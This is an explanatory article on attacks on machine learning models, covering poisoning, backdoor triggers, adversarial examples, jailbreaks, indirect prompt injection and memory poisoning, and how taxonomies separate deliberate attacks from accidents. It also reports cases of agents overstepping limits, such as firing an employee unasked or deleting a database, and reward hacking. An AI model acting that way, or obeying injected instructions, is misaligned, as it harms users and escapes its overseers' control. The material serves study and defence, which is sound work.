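# Attacks on machine learning models from training to deployment, and how they differ from unintentional failures

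## How a model is built, and where an attacker can interfere

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes more from data than from rules written by a programmer. Developers gather examples, an algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs fit them, and the program then processes new inputs. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit this dependence on data, and of defences against them. An attacker can plant false examples before training or give the finished model an input designed to mislead it. Models also fail without an attack, for example on a blurred photograph or an oddly worded question, and the damage can look the same.

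The closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers only deliberate attacks, not ordinary flaws such as inaccuracy.

### What training does

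Take two models. One reads road signs for a car, and the other answers questions and handles email for an office.

The sign reader is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. Given a photograph, it computes a score for each category, such as "stop" or "speed limit", and outputs the one with the highest score. The office assistant runs on a language model, which takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time.

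Both are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A classifier may have a few million parameters, while a large language model may have hundreds of billions. Before training, the parameters are random, so the outputs are useless.

Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong the model's outputs are. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey and history of the field, writes it as L(D, w), where D is the set of training examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and w stands for all the model's parameters. A common loss for a single example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; if p is 0.1, it is about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Developers usually add a term that penalises needlessly complicated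 solutions, then look for the w that makes the total small.

The search goes by slopes. For each parameter, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and the full list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope, again and again:

w ← w − η ∇L(D, w)

η is a small step size. If the slope of the loss with respect to one parameter is 2 and η is 0.01, the parameter falls by 0.02 and the loss drops by roughly 0.04. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples, and training takes many thousands of steps.

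An attacker can use the same calculation, but hold the parameters fixed and work out the slopes with respect to the input, which gives one slope for every pixel of the photograph. Biggio and Roli write that the gradient specifies the direction in which the function varies most, so an attacker who wants a wrong answer can use it to decide how to change the pixels.

### The sign classifier, from photographs to the road

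The developer first collects data by buying or downloading photographs of signs, which contract workers then label. Anyone who supplies photographs can include doctored ones. Labellers can deliberately assign false labels, though they also do so by mistake when tired.

Most developers download a network that somebody else has already trained on a large collection of general photographs (pretraining), rather than start from random parameters. They then continue the training on their own road signs (fine-tuning). This saves money, but the developer inherits whatever the person or company that first trained the network put into it. If the developer rents computers for the training, the company that runs them could also alter the training code or the network.

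During distribution, the finished file goes to a carmaker, and during deployment, the carmaker installs it in a vehicle. The model then performs inference, which means it processes new inputs with its parameters fixed. Those inputs come from the street, where anybody can put things in front of the camera. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers defeated a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Once an attacker has designed such stickers, the attack requires no contact with the car's software. The carmaker may later update the model by retraining it on new photographs from cars in service, which exposes the training data to interference again.

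### The language model, from web pages to an agent

A language model goes through the same stages, but more people are involved. It is trained mostly on text from the public web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens for efficient training, far more than any staff could read. Publishers of such datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text, so an attacker who buys some of the listed domains can change what later users download.

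Pretraining on this text needs no human labels, because the correct answer at each point is the token that came next. It produces a base model with wide abilities, including some that the developer does not want. Fine-tuning then changes how the model responds. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first trained the model on a small set of good answers that people had written. It then collected human comparisons between answers and trained a second model to predict which ones people would prefer. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to adjust the language model until the second model scored its answers highly. Developers use the same steps to make a model refuse harmful requests. An attacker can also interfere through the people who write the answers and comparisons, and attackers at later stages try to remove the refusals.

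Some developers publish the weights, so anyone can alter them or pass on an altered copy. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, and they sometimes let customers fine-tune the model on their own data. In both cases, a different company often builds the product. To make the office assistant, that company writes a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), connects a store of documents, and may add tools such as a web browser or a mail account. If the assistant has tools and software that feeds the result of each action back into the model, it becomes an agent, which is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal someone else set.

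At inference, the system prompt, the user's question and the contents of any email or web page reach the model as one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. A user can jailbreak the model by typing a prompt that gets it to break its developer's rules. A stranger can do something similar remotely through indirect prompt injection, which means writing instructions into a page that the agent will read. The company that deploys a model can seldom check what happened at the start of its development.

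### Goal, knowledge and access

Calling a model secure means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows, and can access or change.

Security engineers sort attackers' goals into integrity, availability and confidentiality. An integrity attack makes the model give the output the attacker wants, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. An availability attack makes the system useless to the people who rely on it, either by ruining its overall accuracy or by sending inputs that use up computing time. A confidentiality attack extracts secret information, such as a training record, the model's parameters or an assistant's system prompt. NIST calls this last goal "privacy", and for generative models such as language models it adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker wants output that the owner has tried to block.

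These goals are less distinct than their names suggest. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, classifies spam that gets through as an integrity failure and legitimate email that gets blocked as an availability failure, even when the attacker wants to block only one particular message. Under NIST's definitions, such a targeted attack would fall under integrity.

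Attackers differ in how much they know about a model. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (the measurements of the input that the model works from), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, and typically collects similar data, trains a substitute model, works out an attack on the substitute and then tries it on the real target. White-box attacks are often unrealistic, but they show the worst case, which a defender needs to know. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, and recent ones on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing about the target, since someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, already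 knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that describe an attacker's access to predictive models such as classifiers. For generative models, they add control of outside resources, which are the documents and web pages that a model takes in while it runs. Being able to read the parameters but not change them counts as knowledge, not access.

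| Access to | Sign classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds doctored photographs | Plants pages where data collectors will find them |
| Labels | Marks stop signs as speed limit signs | Rates bad answers above good ones |
| Parameters | Publishes an altered network for others to build on | Fine-tunes open weights until refusals disappear |
| Code | Tampers with a software library used in training | Does the same |
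| Test inputs | Puts stickers on a sign | Writes an email that the assistant will read |
| Queries | Sends images to an online copy and records the scores | Types prompts and studies the replies |

Labels have a separate row because many attackers cannot control them. For example, a person can upload a malicious file to a security company's collection, but the company's own tools assign its label. Researchers call an attack that works without control over the labels a clean-label attack.

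### Backdoors, triggers and success rates

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model, and a trigger is the input pattern that activates it. Suppose an attacker adds photographs of stop signs with a small white square in one corner to the sign classifier's training data, all labelled "speed limit". The classifier learns to associate the square with that label. It still reads ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but it labels a stop sign with the square "speed limit". This attack requires access to both the training data and the sign. In a language model, the trigger might be a rare phrase that stops the model from refusing harmful requests.

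The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended behaviour. If the model classifies 95 out of 100 stop signs with the white square as speed limits, the rate is 95%. The rate depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to go to the victim's spam folder, and who sends the victim spam full of words that the bid will probably contain. The filter trains on that spam and learns to associate those words with spam. With 300 attack emails aimed at an inbox of 5,000, a contractor who could guess only 30% of the bid's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages. A well-informed contractor could keep the target message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

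### From spam filters to agents

Research in the field began with spam filters because spammers were already attacking them. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described how spammers added innocent words to their messages and broke up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. They modelled the contest as a game in which every change reduces the spammer's payoff, so the spammer stops while the message can still sell the product. They argued that existing methods for data that drift over time were inadequate because they ignored drift that depends on the classifier itself. Their model assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter, one that adds up a weight for each word, to get past it.

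Attacks on training followed, including one on Polygraph, a system that found strings of bytes common to suspicious network traffic and turned them into signatures for catching worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Its designers expected some innocent traffic to get into the pool by mistake, and reported that the system could cope even when such noise made up at least 80% of the pool. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) simulated a worm that sends out a decoy with each copy of itself, designed to draw the system towards the wrong strings. One decoy per copy, or 50% noise, was enough to stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures. They had to test their own reconstruction because the original software was not public, but the comparison is an early measurement of how much less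 deliberate noise than accidental noise a system can tolerate.

Two years later Nelson and colleagues did the same kind of damage to SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, by sending it emails containing an entire dictionary. The filter's owner would correctly label these as spam, and after retraining the filter would treat ordinary words in legitimate mail as evidence of spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000 messages, about 1%, most users would have had no reason to keep the filter on. The attack was larger than this percentage suggests because the emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the genuine mail together.

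For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would resist evasion better than linear ones. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of samples against a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Biggio and Roli explain that the strategy suited linear models, so the result was little guide to how well a better-aimed one could do. That same year Biggio's group used gradients to defeat nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues independently developed much the same technique for deep networks, the many-layered kind that had begun to dominate image recognition. They were trying to see what the networks had learned, not studying security, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected a visible change, such as a different background, but the changes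 they found were almost imperceptible. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Many later papers date the whole field from this work, but Biggio and Roli call that dating a misconception.

Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first backdoor in an image classifier in 2017. Research then grew quickly. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024. By then much of the attention had moved to language models, where attackers could write in plain English and developers had built in refusals that attackers wanted to get around. Agents can also take actions that spam filters could not, so hostile text in a web page can now lead a program to run commands on a computer or send a user's private data to a stranger.

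## What makes a failure deliberate or unintentional

A failure is deliberate if somebody caused it by acting to make a system misbehave, leak information or stop, and unintentional if nobody tried to cause it. Most cases are easy to classify. For example, putting stickers on a stop sign to make a car misread it is an attack, but fog in front of the car's camera is not. However, engineers, standards bodies and legislators have defined the two categories differently, so some failures are deliberate under one definition and unintentional under another.

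### Eleven attacks and six accidents

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers both intentional and unintentional failures so that programmers, lawyers and policymakers can discuss them in the same terms. It defines an intentional failure as one in which an active adversary tries to subvert the system to get a wrong classification, private training data or the underlying algorithm, and it lists eleven kinds. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft and Harvard, revised their list after consulting governments and 23 outside partners.

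| Attack | What the attacker does | Breaks an access rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to get a chosen answer | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features through careful queries | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | Reconstructs the model from its answers | No |
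| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task its owner never intended | No |
| Physical adversarial example | Makes an object, such as patterned glasses, that fools the model | No |
| Data recovery by a malicious provider | Extracts a customer's training data | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | Tampers with a model that other people download | Yes |
| Backdoor | Plants hidden behaviour while training a model for a customer | Yes |
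| Software exploit | Uses a conventional bug in software the model depends on | Yes |

The last column records whether the attacker breaks a traditional technical rule about access, such as by logging in with a stolen password. Seven of the eleven attacks break no such rule. For example, an attacker can copy a model by sending it queries as a paying customer would. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who recovered a credit-risk model from the commercial service BigML with 1,150 queries in ten minutes.

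Three of the four yes answers are qualified. A company that trains models for a customer has the customer's permission to access them, so whether it breaks a rule by misusing that access may depend on the contract. An attack therefore doesn't require a break-in, and a security team that watches only for unauthorised access will miss most of the attacks listed.

The first unintentional failure is reward hacking, in which a system trained by reward finds a way to score well that its designers did not want. Such a system can also cause side effects. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers train or test a model and those in which people use it. Two simulated agents that had learned to avoid lava failed when researchers moved it slightly. Natural adversarial examples are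 unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong, and common corruptions are everyday degradations such as fog, noise or tilt. The last failure is incomplete testing, in which developers never tried the system under realistic conditions, such as when wind has knocked down a stop sign.

Siva Kumar and colleagues define all six unintentional failures as cases where the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This fits the robot, which did exactly what its reward specified, but not a classifier that reads a foggy stop sign as a speed limit, because that answer is incorrect. Their definition of a deliberate failure depends on who caused it, while their definition of an unintentional failure depends on the output, so an ordinary wrong answer with no attacker meets neither. Defining an unintentional failure as one that nobody tried to cause would cover that case.

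### Four other ways to draw the line

Specialists in reliable computing began work on a common vocabulary in 1980, long before most of these attacks existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) presents the mature version, which divides a malfunction into a fault, an error and a failure. A fault is a cause, such as a bug or a hostile command. It produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. If the error reaches the system's users, they experience a failure.

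Avižienis and colleagues classify faults caused by people according to whether the person's objective was malicious and, if it was not, whether the action was deliberate. A programmer who mistypes a number makes a nondeliberate fault. A fault can also be deliberate without being malicious, as when a manager leaves out a safeguard to save money or an operator knowingly skips a procedure without realising what damage could follow.

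A deliberate decision can lead to an unintentional failure, because a failure is deliberate only if someone was trying to cause it. If a carmaker knowingly skips tests in snow and one of its cars crashes in the next snowstorm, the crash is unintentional because nobody at the company was trying to cause it, though the lack of intent does not excuse the company. Avižienis and colleagues further divide nonmalicious faults into accidents and incompetence, and say that a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide which one occurred.

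The NIST taxonomy covers only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that "cause failures outside the context of adversarial use", so whether a flaw is in scope depends on the circumstances of the failure, not on how the flaw arose. For example, a classifier's tendency to misread tilted signs is in scope if a vandal bent the pole, but not if a lorry bent it by accident. This limit keeps the subject manageable for security specialists, but anyone who wants to compare attacks with ordinary errors needs another source for the errors.

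Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) instead sorts 27 failures of AI agents by the kind of harm involved. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while a safety failure typically harms users or society. Siva Kumar co-wrote the taxonomy, which Microsoft announced as a continuation of the 2019 list. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) has since added seven categories.

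A security failure in this sense can happen without an attacker. In one of the scenarios, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, fires the employee without asking. Bryan and colleagues call this "excessive agency" and class it as a security failure. In another scenario, agents pass classified data between themselves, lose its classification label, and show the data to a user who should not see it.

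Safety failures can be hard to distinguish from security failures. In one scenario, an agent assigned to add entries to a database runs short of space and deletes all the existing entries to make room. Bryan and colleagues class this as a safety failure, although losing a database resembles a loss of integrity or availability, which are security concerns. Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a jailbreak can be classed as a safety failure because the model produces harmful text, or as a security failure if the guardrails are treated as worth protecting in their own right.

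Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose using intent to separate safety, which would cover unintended harm, from security, which would cover intentional attacks. The EU AI Act draws a similar distinction in its requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide university admissions (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires them to be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" exploit weaknesses to change what the systems do or how well they work. It lists poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate.

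Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read paragraph 4 of the Act's Article 15 as covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 as covering intentional ones. They object that the Act "artificially splits" a single concept from the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act, which counts both kinds of cause as cyberthreats. The mismatch matters in practice because a certificate under the older law can serve as evidence of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

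They also note that the wording is stricter for faults than for attacks. They attribute the difference to a provider having more control over its own errors than over attackers, who keep adapting to its defences. If courts accept that reading, a provider whose system fails would have some reason to describe the failure as an attack.

Article 15 does not yet apply. It is due to apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. The law firm Cooley says the amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply.

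### Cases that test the definitions

Suppose the sign classifier misclassifies one particular faded stop sign as a speed limit sign. Every car with that software makes the same mistake, and the failure is unintentional because nobody planned it. If someone then notices and moves the sign to a busier junction to cause a crash, the failure there is deliberate, even though the sign and the model haven't changed. The two failures share a flaw but can be labelled separately. Lin and colleagues describe the same progression with bias, where a model's predictable bias is a safety flaw that propagandists can exploit to target disinformation.

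The 2019 list is less clear about this. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify natural adversarial examples as unintentional, yet say that people find them by hard negative mining, which means searching for inputs that the model gets wrong. The classification makes sense if a developer is searching for weaknesses to repair. But a smuggler who searches for ways to pack a bag so that a scanner will misread it is attacking the scanner, even if every bag is ordinary.

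Failures are harder to classify when users provoke a chatbot for fun. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned partly from its conversations, so users who fed it offensive material also affected what it later said to others. Siva Kumar and colleagues list this as poisoning, and note that the attackers needed no privileges beyond a Twitter account. A user who wanted Tay to say vile things was deliberately causing a failure, even if the motive was amusement. But someone who sent the same messages just to see the reply, with no idea that Tay would learn from them, would have contributed to the later failure unintentionally.

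Bryan and colleagues describe two scenarios in which a person changes an agent's behaviour through its memory. In one, an attacker writes an instruction into the memory so that the agent will send him copies of future emails. In the other, a user keeps expressing misogynistic opinions, which the agent stores as part of its picture of the user and gradually starts to repeat. Only the attacker intends to change the agent's behaviour, and their taxonomy classifies his case under security and the user's under safety.

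Whether an insider had permission to do something doesn't settle whether the resulting failure was deliberate. Avižienis and colleagues count corrupt insiders as intruders, along with administrators who exceed their rights. Bryan and colleagues imagine an employee who discovers that he can edit the files behind an automated performance review and adds praise for himself. The software allows the edit, but it is still an attack on the review. By contrast, an engineer might bypass the approval process to improve an office assistant's system prompt and accidentally make the assistant reveal confidential files. That failure is unintentional, even though the engineer broke a rule and the employee arguably did not.

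Article 15 is also unclear about insiders. Its paragraph on attacks refers to a "third party", which may not include an employee of the company that provides the system. Sabotage by such an employee might instead fall under the paragraph on faults, which mentions faults that arise from a system's interaction with people. The law would then treat the sabotage as a matter of robustness, and a security engineer would be unlikely to look for it there.

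Reward hacking presents a different difficulty, because the behaviour can look purposeful even though no person wanted it. The agent that deletes a database to make room for new entries is pursuing a goal, and a person who did the same might be fired. Siva Kumar and colleagues attribute reward hacking to a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of mistake a specification fault: the system complies with its written description, but users discover from the result that the description was wrong. On either account the failure is unintentional, because the person who wrote the goal did not want this outcome and nobody else interfered. If an outsider rewrote the goal so that the agent would delete the data, the same deletion would be deliberate.

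### Whether intent belongs to the cause, the defect or the input

Much of the confusion about whether a failure is deliberate comes from attributing intent to the wrong part of it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that an outside fault can harm a system only if the system already has a vulnerability. The exploit, a script that takes advantage of the vulnerability, is malicious, but the vulnerability itself is typically an honest programming mistake.

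The input is no better as a guide. A classifier receives an array of pixels, and the same array could come from a vandal's sticker or a patch of dirt. The defect and the input can each be innocent or hostile, which gives four combinations for the sign classifier:

| | Ordinary input | Input chosen to cause an error |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental defect | Fog hides part of a sign: unintentional | Someone puts stickers on a sign: deliberate |
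| Planted defect | A scrap of white paper blows onto a stop sign and happens to set off a backdoor: deliberate | The attacker puts the trigger on the sign: deliberate |

A failure can be deliberate even when nobody chose the input that triggered it. For example, someone might train a classifier to misread stop signs with a white square on them. If the wind later blows a scrap of white paper onto a stop sign and the classifier misreads it, the failure is deliberate because of that training, which may have happened years earlier in another country.

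Whether a failure is deliberate depends on the actions that caused it. It is deliberate if anyone, at any point in the chain of causes, acted in order to bring about that kind of failure. Qi and colleagues similarly trace a single chain that begins with adversaries defeating a system's security and ends in harm to the surrounding world, which they treat as a matter of safety.

Collateral damage from an attack is hard to classify. Suppose an attacker poisons a classifier to misread stop signs, and it also becomes worse at reading yield signs. Nobody tried to cause the second problem, but few people would call it an accident. It seems most sensible to count it as part of the attack, because the attacker was already trying to make the classifier misbehave.

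### Evidence of intent

To judge whether a failure was deliberate, investigators can look for evidence that someone chose an input for its effect, adapted to the system's defences or hid the interference. They need such evidence because they cannot observe intent, and attackers rarely explain themselves.

An attacker who chooses inputs for their effect often leaves a trail of attempts. Without access to a model's parameters, the attacker may send many slightly different inputs and keep the ones that bring the answer closer to the target. In a log, this series of similar inputs looks different from the varied questions of ordinary users. The size of the damage can also be a sign of deliberate choice, because an attacker can choose errors that all push the model the same way, while random errors tend to partly cancel out. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that calculates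 doses of warfarin, an anticoagulant, from patients' details. Adding malicious training records at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients.

But people also select inputs for innocent reasons. Developers mine for hard negatives, and users learn which phrasings work and repeat them. Training by reward also selects behaviour for its effect on a score, which is why reward hacking can look much like an attack. Evidence of selection therefore shows that some process was searching for an effect, but not that a hostile person, or any person, was behind it.

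Adaptation is harder to produce by accident. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. She attaches a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message by a known formula. If noise on the line garbles the message, the checksum will almost certainly no longer match, and Bob will know that something went wrong. But if Eve changes the message on purpose, she can calculate a new checksum for her version, and it will pass Bob's test. For Bob to detect Eve's change, Alice needs to attach a code that depends on a secret key that Eve does not have.

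The checksum works against noise because noise does not change in response to it. This suggests a practical test, which is to change the defence and check whether the cause of the errors changes in response. Fog stays the same when a carmaker improves its software for fog, whereas the spammers that Dalvi and colleagues modelled rewrote their messages to get past the filter.

The test can still mislead, because data can change in response to a model when nobody is attacking it. Nolte and colleagues describe feedback loops in which a model changes the data it later receives, as when a film recommendation system gradually alters what its viewers like. An honest user whose question triggers a refusal will also reword it and try again. Changes that respond to the defence and serve the same harmful end each time point to an attacker.

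Concealment means that someone tried to prevent discovery, as with a backdoor in a model that still passes its customer's tests. Siva Kumar and colleagues report a check on a public collection of downloadable models, where developers can publish a digital fingerprint of each file. One model did not match its fingerprint, which the researchers take as a sign of tampering, though a careless update could also cause a mismatch. Another 22 models had no fingerprint with which to check for changes.

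A fault can be hard to see without anyone having hidden it. Ordinary software contains faults that lie dormant for years until an unusual input activates them. Some attackers also act openly, as the people who corrupted the chatbot Tay did on a social network. Concealment is most informative about intent when it took the attacker extra effort and had no other use, such as further training to make a backdoored model pass its tests.

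All of this evidence can also come from a red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems, or a client's, to find weaknesses before others do. Its members choose inputs for their effect, change tactics when a defence stops them and may hide their work from the staff on duty. The failures they cause are deliberate, though not malicious in Avižienis's sense. A log of their queries could be identical to a criminal's, so an investigator would have to find out whether anyone had authorised them.

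## Why a chosen error does more damage than a random one

A sign classifier usually gives the right answer despite the small amount of random noise that every camera adds to its photographs. But an attacker who changes the pixels by no more than that noise does can often make the classifier fail, because the effects of chosen changes add up, while those of random changes mostly cancel out. Similarly, wrong labels in training data do little harm when they fall at random, but a lot when an attacker mislabels the examples that most affect what the model learns.

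### Average and adversarial risk

Average risk is a model's expected loss over the inputs it meets in use. Adversarial risk is its expected loss after someone has made the worst allowed change to each of those inputs. If x is an input, y its correct label and δ a change to the input, then

average risk = E[L(x, y)]

adversarial risk = E[max L(x + δ, y)]

where E is the average over inputs and the maximum runs over every allowed δ. Adversarial risk can never be the smaller of the two, because the attacker is always free to change nothing.

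The definition of adversarial risk depends on which changes to the input are allowed. A common rule for images allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, about 3%, on the assumption that this never alters the correct label. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by much more than that, so a model with low adversarial risk under this rule could still misread the sign.

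If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, both risks are error rates, and they can differ widely. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. The network classified 94.78% of the test photographs correctly, but 0% after an attack within the 8/255 limit. Its average risk was therefore about 5% and its adversarial risk 100%. For most models, researchers can only put a lower bound on adversarial risk, because they cannot try every allowed change and a better attack may find more errors.

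### Ten thousand small changes

The arithmetic is simplest for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "speed limit" and a negative one means "stop". The image has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +1 or −1, and each pixel can change by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An attacker who wants to raise the score brightens each pixel with a weight of +1 and darkens each pixel with a weight of −1. Each change adds 0.01 to the score, so together they add 100.

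Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel gets brighter or darker. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it. They rarely balance exactly, and the typical net change grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so here it is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The attacker's changes are the same size but move the score 100 times as far. With a million pixels, the ratio would be 1,000. Random changes could move the score as far as the attacker's only if every toss matched the sign of that pixel's weight, which for 10,000 pixels has a probability of one in 2 to the power of 10,000.

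If a photograph of a stop sign has a score of −50, an attacker needs to change each pixel by just 0.005 to reach the boundary between the two answers. Random changes would have to be 0.5 per pixel, half the range from black to white, to typically move the score by 50, and they would badly degrade the picture. The attacker can use much smaller changes because the gradient with respect to the input reveals the sign of each weight.

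### Curved boundaries

The boundary between two of a neural network's answers can curve, because the network does more than add up weighted pixels. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the square-root gap still holds if the curve is gentle enough. If an image has d values and the smallest change that alters its label has length r (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), a change in a random direction must be roughly √d × r long to alter the label. It must be longer because only about 1/√d of its length lies along the shortest route to the boundary.

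The theorem also covers an attacker who can change a d-dimensional input only within m randomly chosen directions. This attacker needs a change of length about √(d/m) × r, where r is the length of the smallest change that works when every direction is available. With control over only 1% of the dimensions, the change needs to be about ten times as long as the smallest one, which may still be too small to see. In one demonstration, adding faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a photograph changed a network's answer.

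To define curvature, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary without letting it cross to the other side. The ball can be any size if the boundary is flat but must be small where it bends sharply. The theorem requires the smallest of these balls to have a radius at least 5d/m times r. For purely random noise on an image with 150,000 values, the radius must be over 750,000 times the distance to the boundary, which is a very strict condition.

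Because nobody could measure curvature directly in so many dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices, in which the boundaries looked nearly flat except where several classes met. They then tested the formula on four trained networks, using 1,000 images for each and letting the simulated attacker use between 1% and 100% of the directions. On average, the changes needed were between 1.00 and 1.10 times as long as the formula predicted. This is good evidence that the formula holds for partly random changes, though the tests did not go down to a single random direction. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) later extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including noise that affects only a few pixels and noise that is correlated between pixels.

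### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that resistance to noise and resistance to attack largely determine each other. They based this on the same geometry that explains the square-root gap, even though the gap might suggest that the two have little to do with each other.

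Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise of size 0.1 to a photograph, which means changing each pixel value by an independent random amount from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier misreads 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, the only part of the noise that matters is the part that points straight at it, and this also follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A bell curve goes more than 2.33 standard deviations in one direction 1% of the time. The boundary must therefore be 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, from the original photograph. In general,

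distance to the boundary = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the size of the noise, μ is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The noise added to an image with n values has a typical length of σ√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise of size σ = 0.1 has a length of about 39. If only one noisy copy in a hundred causes an error at that distance, an attacker can find an error at a distance of about 0.23, which is roughly 170 times closer.

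When Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several networks, the distances for most test images were close to the flat-boundary formula's prediction, but the formula can be badly wrong for a particular image. For example, with noise of size 0.08, one network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest image classified as a poodle would be at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong answer found an image classified as an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024.

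Ford and colleagues also apply a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a classifier misreads a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. To keep the typical noisy copy 0.5 away from any error when the noise level σ is 0.1, a classifier could misread no more than about three copies in ten million. The theorem applies to noisy images, not the clean originals, so it doesn't rule out a classifier that resists attacks only on clean images. Ford and colleagues found a network for handwritten digits that came close to this. It had become more resistant to small attacks without getting any better at handling noise.

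### Wrong labels, random and chosen

An attacker who corrupts training data has a similar advantage over random error. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers by watching colleagues search travellers. The colleagues sometimes miss contraband, or find it on an innocent person because somebody else hid it in their bag. Each label is wrong with probability η (not the step size in gradient descent), independently of the other labels and of who the traveller is. The officer has a finite list of possible rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

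The true rule disagrees with a label only when the label is wrong, so its rate of disagreement is η. A rule that misjudges a share ε of travellers disagrees with the label in two situations. Either the rule is right and the label wrong, which happens at a rate of (1 − ε)η, or the rule is wrong and the label right, which happens at a rate of ε(1 − η). These add up to

η + ε(1 − 2η)

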